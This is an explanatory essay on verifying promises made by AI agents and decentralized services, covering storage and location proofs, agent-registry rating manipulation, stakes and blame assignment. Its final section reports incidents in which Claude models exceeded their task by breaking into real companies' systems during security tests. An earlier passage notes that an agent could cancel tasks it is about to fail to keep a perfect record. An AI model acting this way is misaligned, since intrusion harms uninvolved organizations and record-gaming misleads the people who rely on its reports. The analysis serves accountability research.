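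The retailer doesn't need all this evidence for every order. Signatures and the payment service's own limit add almost no work, so every order should have both. Because Solberg's version of the model always gives the same reply to the same input and seed, the retailer can store these and ask for a proof only when someone disputes a refund. The provider has to promise in advance to supply that proof, and it has to keep the committed weights. If it then fails to produce the proof, the retailer has good reason to doubt the reply.

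| Method | Promise it checks | What the verifier trusts | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checks, as in CFEngine | This machine matches its policy | The machine's own report | A local check, by default every 5 minutes | A compromised machine can report success |
| Signatures and credentials | The holder of this key sent the message, and the issuer authorized it | The issuer and the protection of the keys | A fraction of a millisecond per signature | Stolen keys, and valid signatures on orders that an attacker prompted |
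| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded this software | The manufacturer and whoever guards the machine | 1–3% of throughput if well configured, but up to 40% in some setups | Forged reports after physical attacks, or after a software attack on EPYC Milan |
| Complete proof of inference | These committed weights produced this reply | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens in Solberg's test | Hollow models, and systems that check only part of a reply |
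| Sampled proof of inference | Wrong work stays below a set share | Cryptographic assumptions and the tolerance for rounding | 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model in Song's test | Small changes, such as a different refund amount |
| Re-execution with a referee | The agreed program produces this reply | At least one honest operator, and the referee | Two or more runs, or one run and a waiting period | Collusion, or no challenger |
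| Fingerprints, as in TOPLOC | This model, or one very close to it, processed the text | The verifier's own copy of the model | One pass of the text through the model | Changes within the tolerance |
| Outside audit | Average quality matches the promised model | The provider's inability to recognize the test | About 70 questions for a complete switch and 5,700 for a tenth of requests, in the example above | Rare or selective substitution |
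| Formal proof about code | The code has this property for every input covered | The proof checker, the stated property and the compiler | 20 person-years for seL4, and far less human work with AI | Cases outside the assumptions, or different code on the server |

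## Verifying real-world outcomes and penalizing broken promises

The signatures and proofs behind the €120 refund can't show whether the kettle was broken, so the retailer needs someone to check. Suppose it asks the customer to send the kettle back and hires an outside inspector to test it.

The inspector's report, such as "I filled this kettle and it did not boil", is itself a promise until the retailer verifies it. The retailer has to judge the report before relying on it, because the inspector may have tested the wrong kettle or none at all. Checking the retailer's judgment would take another witness.

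A second inspector helps only if the two make their mistakes independently. If each misjudges 5 percent of kettles, both will misjudge the same kettle in 0.25 percent of cases. If the second copies the first, the figure stays at 5 percent. Decentralized infrastructure (services run by many independent operators with no single trusted owner) has faced this problem on a large scale, because it pays strangers for work that the payer cannot see.

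### Proving that data is still there

Storage is the easiest case because a verifier can question the data directly. On the Filecoin network, independent providers store other people's files for payment and deposit collateral. Filecoin's *Proof-of-Spacetime (PoSt)* describes a daily test:

1. The provider seals the data, which means converting it into a specially encoded copy. The copy is divided into units called sectors.
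2. Every sector comes due once in 24 hours, in one of 48 half-hour windows.
3. The blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, generates random challenges, ten for each sector.
4. The provider reads the answers from its sealed copy, combines those for up to 2,349 sectors into one short proof, and publishes it on the ledger.
5. If the proof doesn't arrive, the provider loses part of its collateral.

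A provider could delete the sealed copy and rebuild it for every test, but that would cost more than keeping it. Repeated testing makes lost data much more likely to be detected. Ten random challenges have a 9.6 percent chance of exposing a provider that has lost 1 percent of a sector, while 300 challenges over 30 days have a 95 percent chance.

Filecoin's *Slashing* sets the fee for a faulty sector at 3.51 days of expected rewards. Because honest providers also have outages, a provider with a good record pays nothing in the period when a sector first fails.

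However, a provider can pass this test every day and never send a file to the customer who asks for it. Some providers agreed to keep a second, unsealed copy for fast retrieval, but Filecoin's core protocol does not enforce that agreement, according to FIL Spark, a project that tests retrieval. A newer proof, which the network added in 2025, shows that the provider holds a copy it could deliver immediately, but not that it will deliver it.

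In March, Filecoin (2026) launched a storage service that also tests delivery. It places each file with two providers, requires a proof every 24 hours and stops paying when the proofs stop. A program called DealBot poses as a customer, and providers lose their approval if their success rate for storing or returning its test files falls below 95 percent, or if their fault rate on the daily proofs reaches 1 percent. ProbeLab's *Retrieval Check* explains that DealBot also requests older files on a separate schedule, since a provider may return a file right after the upload but stop doing so later.

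With this repair, verification again depends on a witness's report. Anyone can check a storage proof, but the only evidence of a failed download is DealBot's report, which the provider can dispute by blaming the connection. A provider that learned to recognize DealBot's requests could also prioritize them.

### Hotspots that vouch for each other

Location is harder to verify because the owner of a radio can register it at any address. Helium pays private owners of small radio hotspots to provide wireless coverage for sensors and other devices. In its proof of coverage, one hotspot transmits a beacon, and the hotspots that receive it act as witnesses. The Helium Foundation's *Purpose and Goals* credits the rewards for this checking with the rapid spread of hundreds of thousands of hotspots, but acknowledges that the rewards also gave some owners a reason to collect tokens without providing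 useful coverage.

Requiring more witnesses would not stop an owner from putting twenty hotspots in one apartment, registering them at twenty addresses across a city and having them confirm each other's beacons. *Practical Location Validation in Participatory Sensing Through Mobile WiFi Hotspots* (2018) had already defined this as a collusion attack, in which each member of a group claims a false position and the others validate it.

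In January 2022, Helium's community allowed the company Nova Labs to exclude suspected cheaters from rewards. Helium's *IOT Denylist Evolution* (2023) reports that the detection software wrongly flagged a small but noticeable share of hotspots, and that owners sent more appeals than the volunteer reviewers could handle. Many appeals contained false information, and some hotspots stayed on the denylist for weeks or months before anyone reviewed them.

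The replacement, planned for August 2023, generates a new list every week. One test uses NASA elevation data to measure how much terrain blocks the line between a hotspot and its witnesses. It flags a hotspot whose signals supposedly pass through far more rock than usual, with a threshold of three standard deviations from the network's average. Another test compares the sets of witnesses, $W_A$ and $W_B$, of two hotspots:

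$$J(A, B) = \frac{|W_A \cap W_B|}{|W_A \cup W_B|}$$

If two hotspots have ten witnesses each and share five, they share five of 15 distinct witnesses, a ratio of about 0.33. This ratio should fall as the distance between the hotspots grows. If two hotspots have reported locations far apart but share nearly all their witnesses, they are probably close together, or someone is relaying their signals.

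Under the new rules, owners can no longer appeal an individual listing, though they can try to show that the algorithm is flawed. Nova Labs can still add hotspots by hand in an emergency, but these entries expire after 14 days.

Helium's account doesn't say how many hotspots it caught. GETKINETIK Bureau, a small unofficial site, flagged 69,654 of 1,008,056 devices (6.91 percent) for suspicious coordinates, including 502 at a single point. It warns that this does not prove fraud, since devices in a dense building can legitimately share a coordinate. The figure is better for choosing which devices to investigate than for estimating how many are cheating.

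Other proposed checks can also get locations wrong. Zyvoloski proposed lowering an indoor Wi-Fi hotspot's trust score to 0.25 if its registered location is 201 to 300 meters from where an outside service such as Skyhook places it, and to zero if the gap is larger. Skyhook is less accurate where there are few Wi-Fi signals, so this rule could penalize honest owners in remote areas. H-Baguette considered using IP addresses instead, but some providers' addresses point to a place hundreds of kilometers from the hotspot.

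A hotspot in the right place can still deliver poor service. In *Trust or Bust*, Shastri, Atrey and colleagues (2025) built an experimental network in which users paid for connection time. By slowing a download throughout the session, the provider kept the user connected longer and raised its profit by up to 378 percent. Slowing it in shorter bursts earned about as much and was harder to notice. Shastri and colleagues note that existing tests have trouble distinguishing deliberate slowing from ordinary congestion. Charging per file instead of by time would remove the incentive to slow downloads.

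### Facts from outside the ledger

Programs on a blockchain can hold money and pay it out automatically, but they can read only what is on the ledger. If a payment depends on an exchange rate or a delivery, someone has to put that information on the ledger. An oracle is a service that does this, usually by combining reports from several sources.

The method of combining reports can change the outcome. Suppose a customer paid $100 and the retailer refunds in euros. Five reporters give the value of a dollar as €0.91, €0.92, €0.92, €0.93 and €9.20. The mean would produce a refund of about €258, while the median would produce €92. One bad report can move a mean by any amount, but an attacker needs about half the reports to control a median. The median loses this protection if all five reporters copy the same website.

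An accurate feed can also cause a loss. In October 2022, a trader drove up the price of MNGO, the token of the lending platform Mango Markets, on exchanges that supplied the platform's price feed. He then borrowed more than $110 million against his inflated position. The feed reported real trades, so penalizing its reporters would have achieved nothing. Platforms can make such attacks more expensive by averaging prices over a longer period and limiting loans against thinly traded tokens.

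For the kettle, the courier's tracking system could serve as a feed. It can report that a box of a certain weight arrived at the warehouse on Tuesday, but not that the box contains a kettle. The report of arrival is enough to start the 24-hour refund period if the retailer has promised to count from arrival.

### A public register of AI agents

AI agents from different companies have the same difficulty as Helium's hotspots, since each may know nothing about the other except what it announces. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for the blockchain Ethereum with three registries:

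- The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients.
- The validation registry records checks by independent validators, who might repeat the agent's work or examine a cryptographic proof or an attestation.

The file therefore contains the agent's offers, and the other two registries contain assessments by other parties. De Rossi and colleagues left each user to check that an agent owns its web domain, to avoid depending on an oracle. A later version of the specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns that it cannot guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

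An agent's number is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation without earning it. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer pointed out that the registration also does not cover the language model, a gap that decentralized identifiers share. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends an identity that links the operator, the model or software version, the wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behavior.

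#### What the registries contain

The standard went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
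| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders. The validation registry, which was supposed to provide the strongest evidence, had no confirmed deployment on any of the three main networks during the study.

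To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account, and grouped those with a common source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because a company might fund accounts for many unrelated customers. Two other findings also suggest coordination. The largest groups went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, and only 76 reviewers wrote all the ratings on BNB Smart Chain.

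False ratings can hurt competitors as well as promote friends. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score on Ethereum by 11.0 points but lowered it on BNB Smart Chain by 9.1.

#### Moving a score

The earlier specification limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to authorize each reviewer. The deployed version has neither rule. An owner cannot rate its own agent, but it can open a new account and rate the agent from there. Since clients use the same field for ratings, response times and revenue in dollars, the registry accepts almost any number. For an agent with $n$ ratings and a mean of $m$, a single rating of

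$$v = (n + 1)\tau - nm$$

moves the mean to any target $\tau$. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

Limiting the range makes this harder, but not by much. If the highest permitted rating is 100, the number of top ratings needed to raise the mean to $\tau$ is

$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau - m}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

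An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one more rating, which cost less than six cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, fixing a scale for each kind of rating, and capping the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds. They would also require reviewers to show proof of a payment or a completed task. This proof isn't enough without the other measures, because an owner can pay its own agent from a new account and lose only the transaction fee. A client choosing an agent today should give more weight to a few ratings from companies it knows than to a thousand from unknown accounts.

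### Turning a record into an expectation

Suppose the retailer has its own honest records, which show that it hired the same inspector 50 times, rechecked every kettle, and found that the inspector kept 48 promises and broke two. In promise theory, trust belongs to the party that assesses the promise. Bergstra and Burgess say a promise stays open until its maker keeps, breaks or withdraws it, or it becomes outdated, and they expect trust to change mostly after an assessment.

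Burgess discusses several ways to put numbers on this process, including Bayesian probability, in which a party starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives. A retailer that knows nothing about the inspector can start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate of promise-keeping between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. After $s$ kept promises out of $n$, the expected rate is

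$$\frac{s + 1}{n + 2} = \frac{48 + 1}{50 + 2} \approx 94.2\%$$

Under the same assumptions, the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying between about 87 and 99 percent. Keeping the next promise would raise the expected rate to 94.3 percent, and breaking it would lower the expected rate to 92.5 percent.

This method ignores the order of events. Burgess also describes a running average that gradually forgets old results:

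$$\bar{x}_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\bar{x}_{\text{old}} + (1 - \lambda)\,x$$

Here $x$ is 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one, and a smaller $\lambda$ means faster forgetting. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and a starting value of 1, an inspector that broke its first two promises and kept the next 48 ends at 99.9 percent, while one that kept 48 and then broke two ends at 81 percent. Forgetting is useful for AI agents because a record from before a model update describes a different model. When the developer announces an update, the retailer should reduce the weight of the old record instead of waiting for failures to accumulate.

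The rate of kept promises also depends on how withdrawn promises are counted. If the inspector also withdrew ten promises shortly before they were due, the rate stays at 94.2 percent when those ten are left out but falls to 49/62, or 79 percent, when they count as broken. If withdrawals are left out, an AI agent can keep a perfect record by canceling every task it is about to fail.

#### The one promise that matters

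Now the retailer wants the inspector to examine a pallet of coffee machines that a business customer has returned, with several thousand euros at stake. The 94 percent figure comes from inspections of kettles, where the inspector could gain very little by lying.

Suppose there are two kinds of inspector. An honest one keeps 96 percent of its promises, large or small. A patient cheat also keeps 96 percent of its small promises but lies as soon as enough money is involved. Both are equally likely to produce a record of 48 out of 50, so Bayes' rule leaves the retailer's initial suspicion unchanged:

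$$\frac{P(\text{cheat} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{cheat})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{cheat})}{P(\text{honest})} = 1 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9}$$

If the retailer initially thought one inspector in ten was a cheat, it should still think so after 50 kettles. The chance of a truthful report on the pallet is then 0.9 × 0.96, or about 86 percent, and another thousand kettles wouldn't improve it. Treating large jobs as a separate category doesn't help, because the retailer has no large jobs on record and the uniform prior gives 50 percent.

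An AI agent can have the same problem without being patient or cunning. A refund agent that handles 50 kettle refunds correctly may never have seen a bulk return, so its record is little evidence of how it will interpret one. The experiments with games of broken promises found that the same model can keep its word in one setting and break it in another. The retailer can test the agent on simulated bulk returns before release, if the agent can't tell them from real ones.

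### Holding the money until the work is done

With escrow, a third party holds a payment until a condition is met. Suppose the retailer deposits the inspector's fee of €200. With $f$ for the fee and $k$ for the arrival of a report by Friday, the escrow holder makes two promises:

$$\text{holder} \xrightarrow{\;+\text{pay } f\,|\,k\;} \text{inspector} \qquad\qquad \text{holder} \xrightarrow{\;+\text{return } f\,|\,\neg k\;} \text{retailer}$$

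Both promises concern the holder's own conduct, so it can keep them without controlling the inspector. The retailer cannot receive the report and refuse to pay, and the inspector cannot take the money without sending a report. The holder can confirm that a report arrived but not that it is true, so the inspector can still collect €200 for a made-up report.

Small, frequent payments can replace a large deposit. Filecoin's new service costs $2.50 a month for each copy of a tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) of data, and payments stop when the provider stops proving that it still has the data. A customer therefore risks paying about eight cents per copy of a tebibyte for a day without storage. The lost files may be worth far more, so the service keeps two copies.

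### How large a stake has to be

A stake is money that a party deposits and loses if someone shows that it broke a promise. Suppose the business customer offers the inspector €1,000 to report that working coffee machines are broken. The retailer has a second inspector recheck one pallet in five, and this always reveals a lie. If $G$ is the gain from cheating, $p$ the chance of detection and $S$ the stake, cheating doesn't pay when

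$$pS > G \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S > \frac{G}{p} = \frac{€1{,}000}{0.2} = €5{,}000$$

This assumes that the inspector keeps the bribe even when caught. If it has to return the money, a stake above €4,000 is enough.

The calculation changes if the test also accuses honest inspectors, as Helium's did with hotspots. With a false-alarm rate $q$ of 1 percent, an honest inspector expects to lose €50 per pallet on a €5,000 stake, and will either add this to its fee or decline the work. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because honesty no longer protects the stake completely. The requirement becomes

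$$S > \frac{G}{p - q} = \frac{€1{,}000}{0.19} \approx €5{,}263$$

If the test accused honest and dishonest inspectors equally often, no stake would be large enough.

A stake also has to cover everything a party could gain before losing the stake. Suppose the inspector examines ten pallets in a week against one €5,000 deposit and takes a bribe for each. It gains €10,000, and the chance that at least one recheck catches it is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent. Its expected loss is about €4,460, so cheating is profitable. The stake would have to exceed €11,200 to deter it. This matters especially for AI agents because they can make thousands of promises at once.

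#### Faults that nobody can prove

Confiscating a deposit requires evidence that convinces the deposit's holder. Computation can provide that evidence because it can be repeated. In another post in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, the developers of AgentChain describe a system in which a client puts payment in escrow and a worker deposits a stake before returning a result. If anyone challenges the result in time, the two sides search for the step where their computations diverge, much as in Verde, and the loser forfeits its stake. But nobody can repeat a physical event, such as the inspector switching on a coffee machine, in the same way.

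A promise that an AI agent will file a reason within an hour is suitable for a stake because a timestamp can show that the reason was filed late. A promise that the agent will use good judgment is unsuitable because any dispute over the retailer's penalty would depend on a witness's opinion, and the agent's deployer would have an incentive to influence that witness.

#### Who checks the verifiers?

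Shelby, a design for a decentralized storage network, pays its storage providers to audit each other. According to *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025), an auditor earns a fixed reward for each audit it reports as successful. On its own, this rule would encourage auditors to pass every provider without checking. *Shelby* (2025) therefore has the blockchain select some of the reported passes at random and require the auditor to produce the proof it received. An auditor without a valid proof loses part of its stake.

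Providers cannot take another provider's stake by voting, so a dishonest majority cannot punish an honest minority. Every penalty requires cryptographic evidence. The design works because an honest audit produces a proof that the auditor could not have invented. An inspector's photographs of a coffee machine do not provide such proof, because the inspector could have taken them last month.

For inspections, the retailer can choose the second inspector at random and keep its identity secret until it has reported, so the customer doesn't know whom to bribe. If both inspectors belong to the same company, the retailer pays for a second report that isn't independent of the first.

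#### Whose money is it?

An AI agent usually has no money of its own, so its deployer supplies the stake. Losing that stake can lead the deployer to add a check to its code or choose another model, but it does not directly affect how the model handles the next refund. If the developer changed the model without notice, the deployer may pay for a decision it didn't make. A deposit from the developer would better address that fault. The developer controls whether it gives 30 days' notice, and the date of its announcement is easy to prove.

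A stake also may not cover the victim's loss. A €5,000 deposit may deter a €1,000 fraud, but it will not cover a company's €50,000 loss from a false report. Escrow, stakes and compensation serve different purposes, and a contract that provides only for a penalty may leave the injured party with nothing.

### Which promises can be checked today

The methods work best when a promise has a definite result that somebody can test repeatedly at low cost. For the four parties in the refund and deletion cases, this leads to the following judgments:

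| Party | Promise | Can outsiders check it today? | Suitable for a stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keep a model available and give 30 days' notice before withdrawing it | Yes, with regular test requests and the dated announcement | Yes |
| Developer | Train the model in a certain way | Only with a witness inside the company | Rarely |
| Deployer | Pay by bank transfer if the AI agent fails | Yes, with test purchases and bank records | Yes, or money held in escrow |
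| Deployer | Read every report of a refused order | Partly, by sending test reports and timing the response | Only for missed deadlines |
| AI agent | File a reason within an hour | Yes, from the time of the entry | Yes, with the deployer's money |
| AI agent | Give a true reason for the refund | Only if someone inspects the product | Only if the inspection leaves good evidence |
| AI agent | Handle a rare, expensive case correctly | Not from its record of ordinary cases | Only if the contract defines the correct result |
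| Target system | Send the money within 20 hours | Yes, from its transaction record and the recipient's bank | Yes |
| Target system | Keep a file and return it on request | Yes, with storage proofs for keeping it and test downloads for returning it | Yes for storage, with more disputes over retrieval |
| Target system | Erase every copy of a customer's record | No, though an audit may find a copy | Only in theory |

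Erasure is the hardest of these promises to verify. A supplier can prove that it holds a record by answering random questions about the contents, but failing to answer doesn't prove that it has erased the record. The supplier would lose its stake only if someone discovered a hidden copy. If keeping the record is worth €1,000 to the supplier and the chance of discovery is 1 percent, the stake would have to exceed €100,000 to deter it. The company would do better to give the supplier less data, or to encrypt the record and keep the key, which it can later destroy to make the supplier's copies unreadable.

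## Deciding who is responsible when a promise fails

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer €1,200 for a kettle that cost €120. The model added a zero, the wrapper's check failed to catch it, and the payment service accepted the order despite its limit of €150 per purchase. The customer has already spent the money. The retailer has to find out what to repair and who should bear the €1,080 loss, and the party that should bear the loss may not be the one whose system needs repair.

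### The Downstream Principle

A party is downstream of another if it receives what the other offers. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess defines the Downstream Principle as the claim that whoever receives an offer has "the ultimate power of decision" over what comes of it. The receiver can refuse the offer, take part of it or look for a better one. Burgess concludes that the receiver is generally responsible for the outcome. On this view, if a supplier breaks its promise, the receiver has only its own policy to blame, because it could have planned for the failure by arranging a second supplier.

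He distinguishes two kinds of responsibility:

- Causal responsibility applies to a party that relies on another's promise in order to keep its own. It refers to the party's freedom to obtain the same service elsewhere.
- Moral responsibility, or culpability, is a human judgment about whether an outcome came from good or bad intent. Norms and laws can define it, but promise theory cannot.

Burgess uses "causal" in an unusual sense. Ordinarily, a party causes a loss if its conduct leads to it. In Burgess's sense, a retailer that could have signed up a second payment service is causally responsible for refunds that fail during an outage, even if it did nothing to bring about the outage. This definition is useful for planning because the retailer can promise to keep a backup, but cannot promise that the payment service will stay online.

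Responsibility is less clear when no second supplier exists. Burgess says that a party with only one supplier has effectively "promised away its own independence". One could infer that this party has no causal responsibility, since it cannot go elsewhere. But he adds that users are always responsible for their use of a service, because nobody forced them to use it. He seems to treat the lack of alternatives as the result of an earlier choice. That is fair to a retailer that signed an exclusive contract, but not to a customer who can get a refund only from the shop that sold the kettle.

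### Who answers for what in an AI agent

In his August 2026 paper, Burgess applies the principle to each party in turn. The last column of the table adds the €1,200 refund.

| Party | Responsibility according to Burgess | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's provider | Accepting prompts and responding to them | The model replied with the wrong amount |
| AI agent (the coordinating program) | Accepting the reply and acting on it, with "ultimate responsibility" for protecting the end user and cleaning up harm to others | The wrapper sent the order |
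| Tools | Allowing access under their own controls | The payment service accepted the order |
| Owner of the AI agent | "Ultimate responsibility for its agents" | The retailer put a faulty check to use |
| End user | "Final responsibility" for using the whole chain of services | The customer asked for a refund |

Three parties have ultimate or final responsibility. One way to resolve this contradiction is to say that each party makes the final decision about something different. The customer decides whether to use the shop's service, the retailer decides whether the agent runs, and the agent decides whether to send a given order. This doesn't determine who pays the €1,080.

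The agent can't pay when a promise fails, since it has no money of its own. Burgess imagines people treating an AI agent first as an artifact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. He also accepts that an investigation will rarely find a single culprit and will more often end in a compromise among several parties.

His treatment of terms and conditions is more one-sided. He holds that once users have agreed to use a tool at their own risk, they are responsible for using it safely, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs. A payment service that accepts an order eight times its limit probably has a serious bug. But a contract can transfer responsibility only between the parties that accept it, so the retailer's agreement with the payment service does not bind a bystander whom the agent harms.

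### When the target lets an intruder in

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's server and copies its files. The server is downstream because it receives the agent's requests. Burgess says that the configuration of a tool is responsible for allowing access. Taken literally, this makes the company responsible for the break-in. Burgess adds that any attempt to push responsibility upstream is "bound to end in frustration and conflict".

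Burgess could reply that this responsibility is only causal. The company was in a position to stop the intruder, but people may still judge the intruder culpable, as they would blame a burglar who got past a weak lock. This reply avoids the absurd result but weakens the theory. He offers the Downstream Principle as a systematic way to settle who should be legally responsible, and it settles much less than that if all the blame depends on a separate human judgment.

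A better reply is that the company never promised to accept the intruder's request. Burgess's definition concerns the receiver of an offered promise, and the intruder's request is an imposition. Burgess also describes a lock and its key as promises that select a particular pair of parties. Someone who picks the lock opens the door without becoming a party that the owner agreed to admit.

This reply is weaker if the server has no lock. According to Burgess, the shape and location of a door handle signal a promise to open the door. By the same reasoning, a database that answers queries from anyone seems to promise its contents to the public, even if an employee left it open by mistake. An outsider may be unable to tell a public service from a misconfigured private one unless the contents make the difference obvious.

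Negligence can also shift the blame, and Burgess says this applies to negligent policies for accepting promises as well as for offering them. A company that never changed a default password may therefore share the blame with whoever released an agent capable of guessing it. But "negligent" implies a standard of reasonable care, which has to come from law or professional practice because promise theory doesn't contain one.

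Finally, the company did not rely on the intruder for anything, so it could not have avoided the problem by replacing the intruder with another supplier. It did rely on the maker of its server software, but if no comparable product existed, it had less freedom to protect itself than the Downstream Principle assumes.

None of these replies resolves a more basic difficulty. Only what one party offers and the other accepts can pass between them, so an intrusion needs both the intruder's request and the server's response. The request is still necessary even though the server acts last. Holding each party responsible for its own part fits the central rule better. The company is then responsible for how it protected the server, and the party behind the agent is responsible for sending the agent there.

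### Tracing a failure through recorded duties

In *Assigning responsibility for failed obligations*, Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2008) trace a failed obligation back to the obligations that should have made it possible to fulfill. The method is most useful when several obligations have failed.

In an example from the keynote slides by Winsborough and colleagues, a manager named Carol has to submit a situation report to her boss. She has assigned both Alice and Bob to prepare a report, but neither does, so Carol has nothing to submit.

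The dependencies alone do not show whether Alice or Bob is at fault, because Carol could have submitted her report if either had done the work. If preparing such reports is Alice's main job and Bob received the task only as a training exercise, Alice is at fault. But if Alice had a family emergency and Bob assured her that he would take over, Bob is at fault.

A numerical measure of responsibility has the same problem. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each contributor to an outcome the degree

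$$\frac{1}{1 + k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that contributor's conduct made the difference. If a candidate wins 11–0, five votes would have to switch before any one remaining vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

Alice and Bob each have a degree of 1, because one draft from either would have been enough. If Carol had needed both drafts, each would have a degree of 1/2, because one draft alone would not have helped her. In the €1,200 refund, the wrapper and the payment service each have a degree of 1, because either could have stopped the payment. Adding a second safeguard therefore does not reduce the responsibility for the first. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so the retailer cannot use them directly as shares of the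 bill.

Irwin and colleagues' solution is to record responsibility while the system operates. It works roughly like this:

1. When a new obligation arises, the system finds the pending obligations that could enable it.
2. A policy selects which of them are responsible for it. One simple policy selects the first obligation that ensures the party will have the necessary permission.
3. The system updates these links as parties take on, fulfill or miss obligations.
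4. When an obligation fails, an investigator follows the links back to earlier obligations that the parties could have fulfilled but did not.

The ideal result is a minimal set of missed obligations that, if fulfilled, would have made the failed one possible. Carol's report has two such sets, one containing Alice's task and the other Bob's. If Carol assigned Alice first, the simple policy selects the set with Alice's task. If Bob later agreed to take over, the record is useful only if the system lets them transfer the responsibility.

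Every policy must count an obligation as responsible for any other obligation it is strictly necessary for, and must not count it as responsible for any it cannot affect. Organizations can decide the cases in between. Being responsible does not imply being at fault. If Alice could not open the sales figures because an administrator had never given her access, the investigation continues with the administrator.

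Carol's case shows how far the two approaches can differ. She is downstream of Alice and Bob, and she already had the second supplier that Burgess recommends. Under the Downstream Principle, she should still have arranged a third source or written the report herself. By the same reasoning, her boss, who is downstream of her, should not have relied on her. Responsibility therefore keeps shifting toward whoever suffers the loss. The method of Irwin and colleagues places responsibility on whoever left a duty undone, but only if someone had assigned and recorded that duty beforehand.

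#### Causing a harm and being liable for it

Ben Ghorbel-Talbi, Cuppens and colleagues, in *Delegation of Obligations and Responsibility*, combine causation with duty. They separate functional responsibility, which means being the one expected to do the work, from causal responsibility and from liability. In the simplest case, party $a$ is liable to party $b$ for a harm $p$ under a contract or law $x$ if

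$$L(a, p, b, x) = CR_a\,p \;\wedge\; O(a, \neg p, b, x)$$

$CR_a\,p$ means that $a$ contributed causally to the harm, in the ordinary sense. The other term means that $a$ had an obligation toward $b$ to prevent it. Both conditions are necessary. Two shops on the same street may cause each other to lose income, but neither is liable as long as it follows the rules of commerce.

A party that delegates a duty can keep, share or pass on the liability. For example, a conference reviewer may ask a colleague to review a paper but remain liable to the conference for the deadline. The colleague is then liable only to the reviewer. A retailer that uses an outside payment service can make the same arrangement, so customers complain to the retailer and the retailer complains to the payment service.

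Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi (2026) propose a formal way to divide liability among the suppliers of an autonomous system's components, which manufacturers could write into their contracts. The retailer and the payment service could similarly agree beforehand how to split the cost of an excessive refund if both their checks fail, which would be easier than negotiating after the refund has been paid.

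### The security tests of 2026

In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models entered real computer systems without authorization. Each model was doing a security exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. One evaluation partner had built all the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

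The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic had studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

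#### Who had promised what

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner. The promises and announcements were as follows:

| Party | What it had promised or announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation partner | A test environment, which Anthropic expected to be isolated from the internet | The environment had internet access |
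| Anthropic, running the tests | A statement to the models that they had no internet access | The statement was false, and Anthropic didn't know it |
| Anthropic, as developer | Models with safety training, audited before release | The audits did not reveal how serious the misconduct could be |
| Claude models | To look for the hidden information; no prompt limited where they could look | They continued the search in real systems |
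| Affected organizations | Nothing to any of the others | The models entered their systems |

With $i$ for isolation, a proper arrangement would have contained this pair:

$$\text{partner} \xrightarrow{\;+i\;} \text{Anthropic} \qquad\qquad \text{Anthropic} \xrightarrow{\;-i\;} \text{partner}$$

If the partner had promised isolation, it broke that promise. If it had promised only a working exercise, Anthropic relied on isolation that nobody had promised. Either way, Anthropic could have tested the connection before each run.

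Anthropic also broke promise theory's central rule, that each party can promise only its own conduct, when it told the models "You have no internet access" about an environment the partner had configured. In August, Anthropic began asking outside testers to write instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims about the environment. An instruction is an imposition, so the model may ignore it. But it remains valid when the configuration is wrong, and it makes a violation easier to identify.

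#### Applying the two methods

By the Downstream Principle, Anthropic was responsible for accepting the test environment without checking it, because it could have added its own barrier or used another supplier. The coordinating program was responsible for acting on the models' replies. The affected organizations were last in the chain, so a literal reading of the principle makes them responsible for the intrusions. Some had weak protection and good reason to fix it. But they had not agreed to be tested and, according to the July report, the two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

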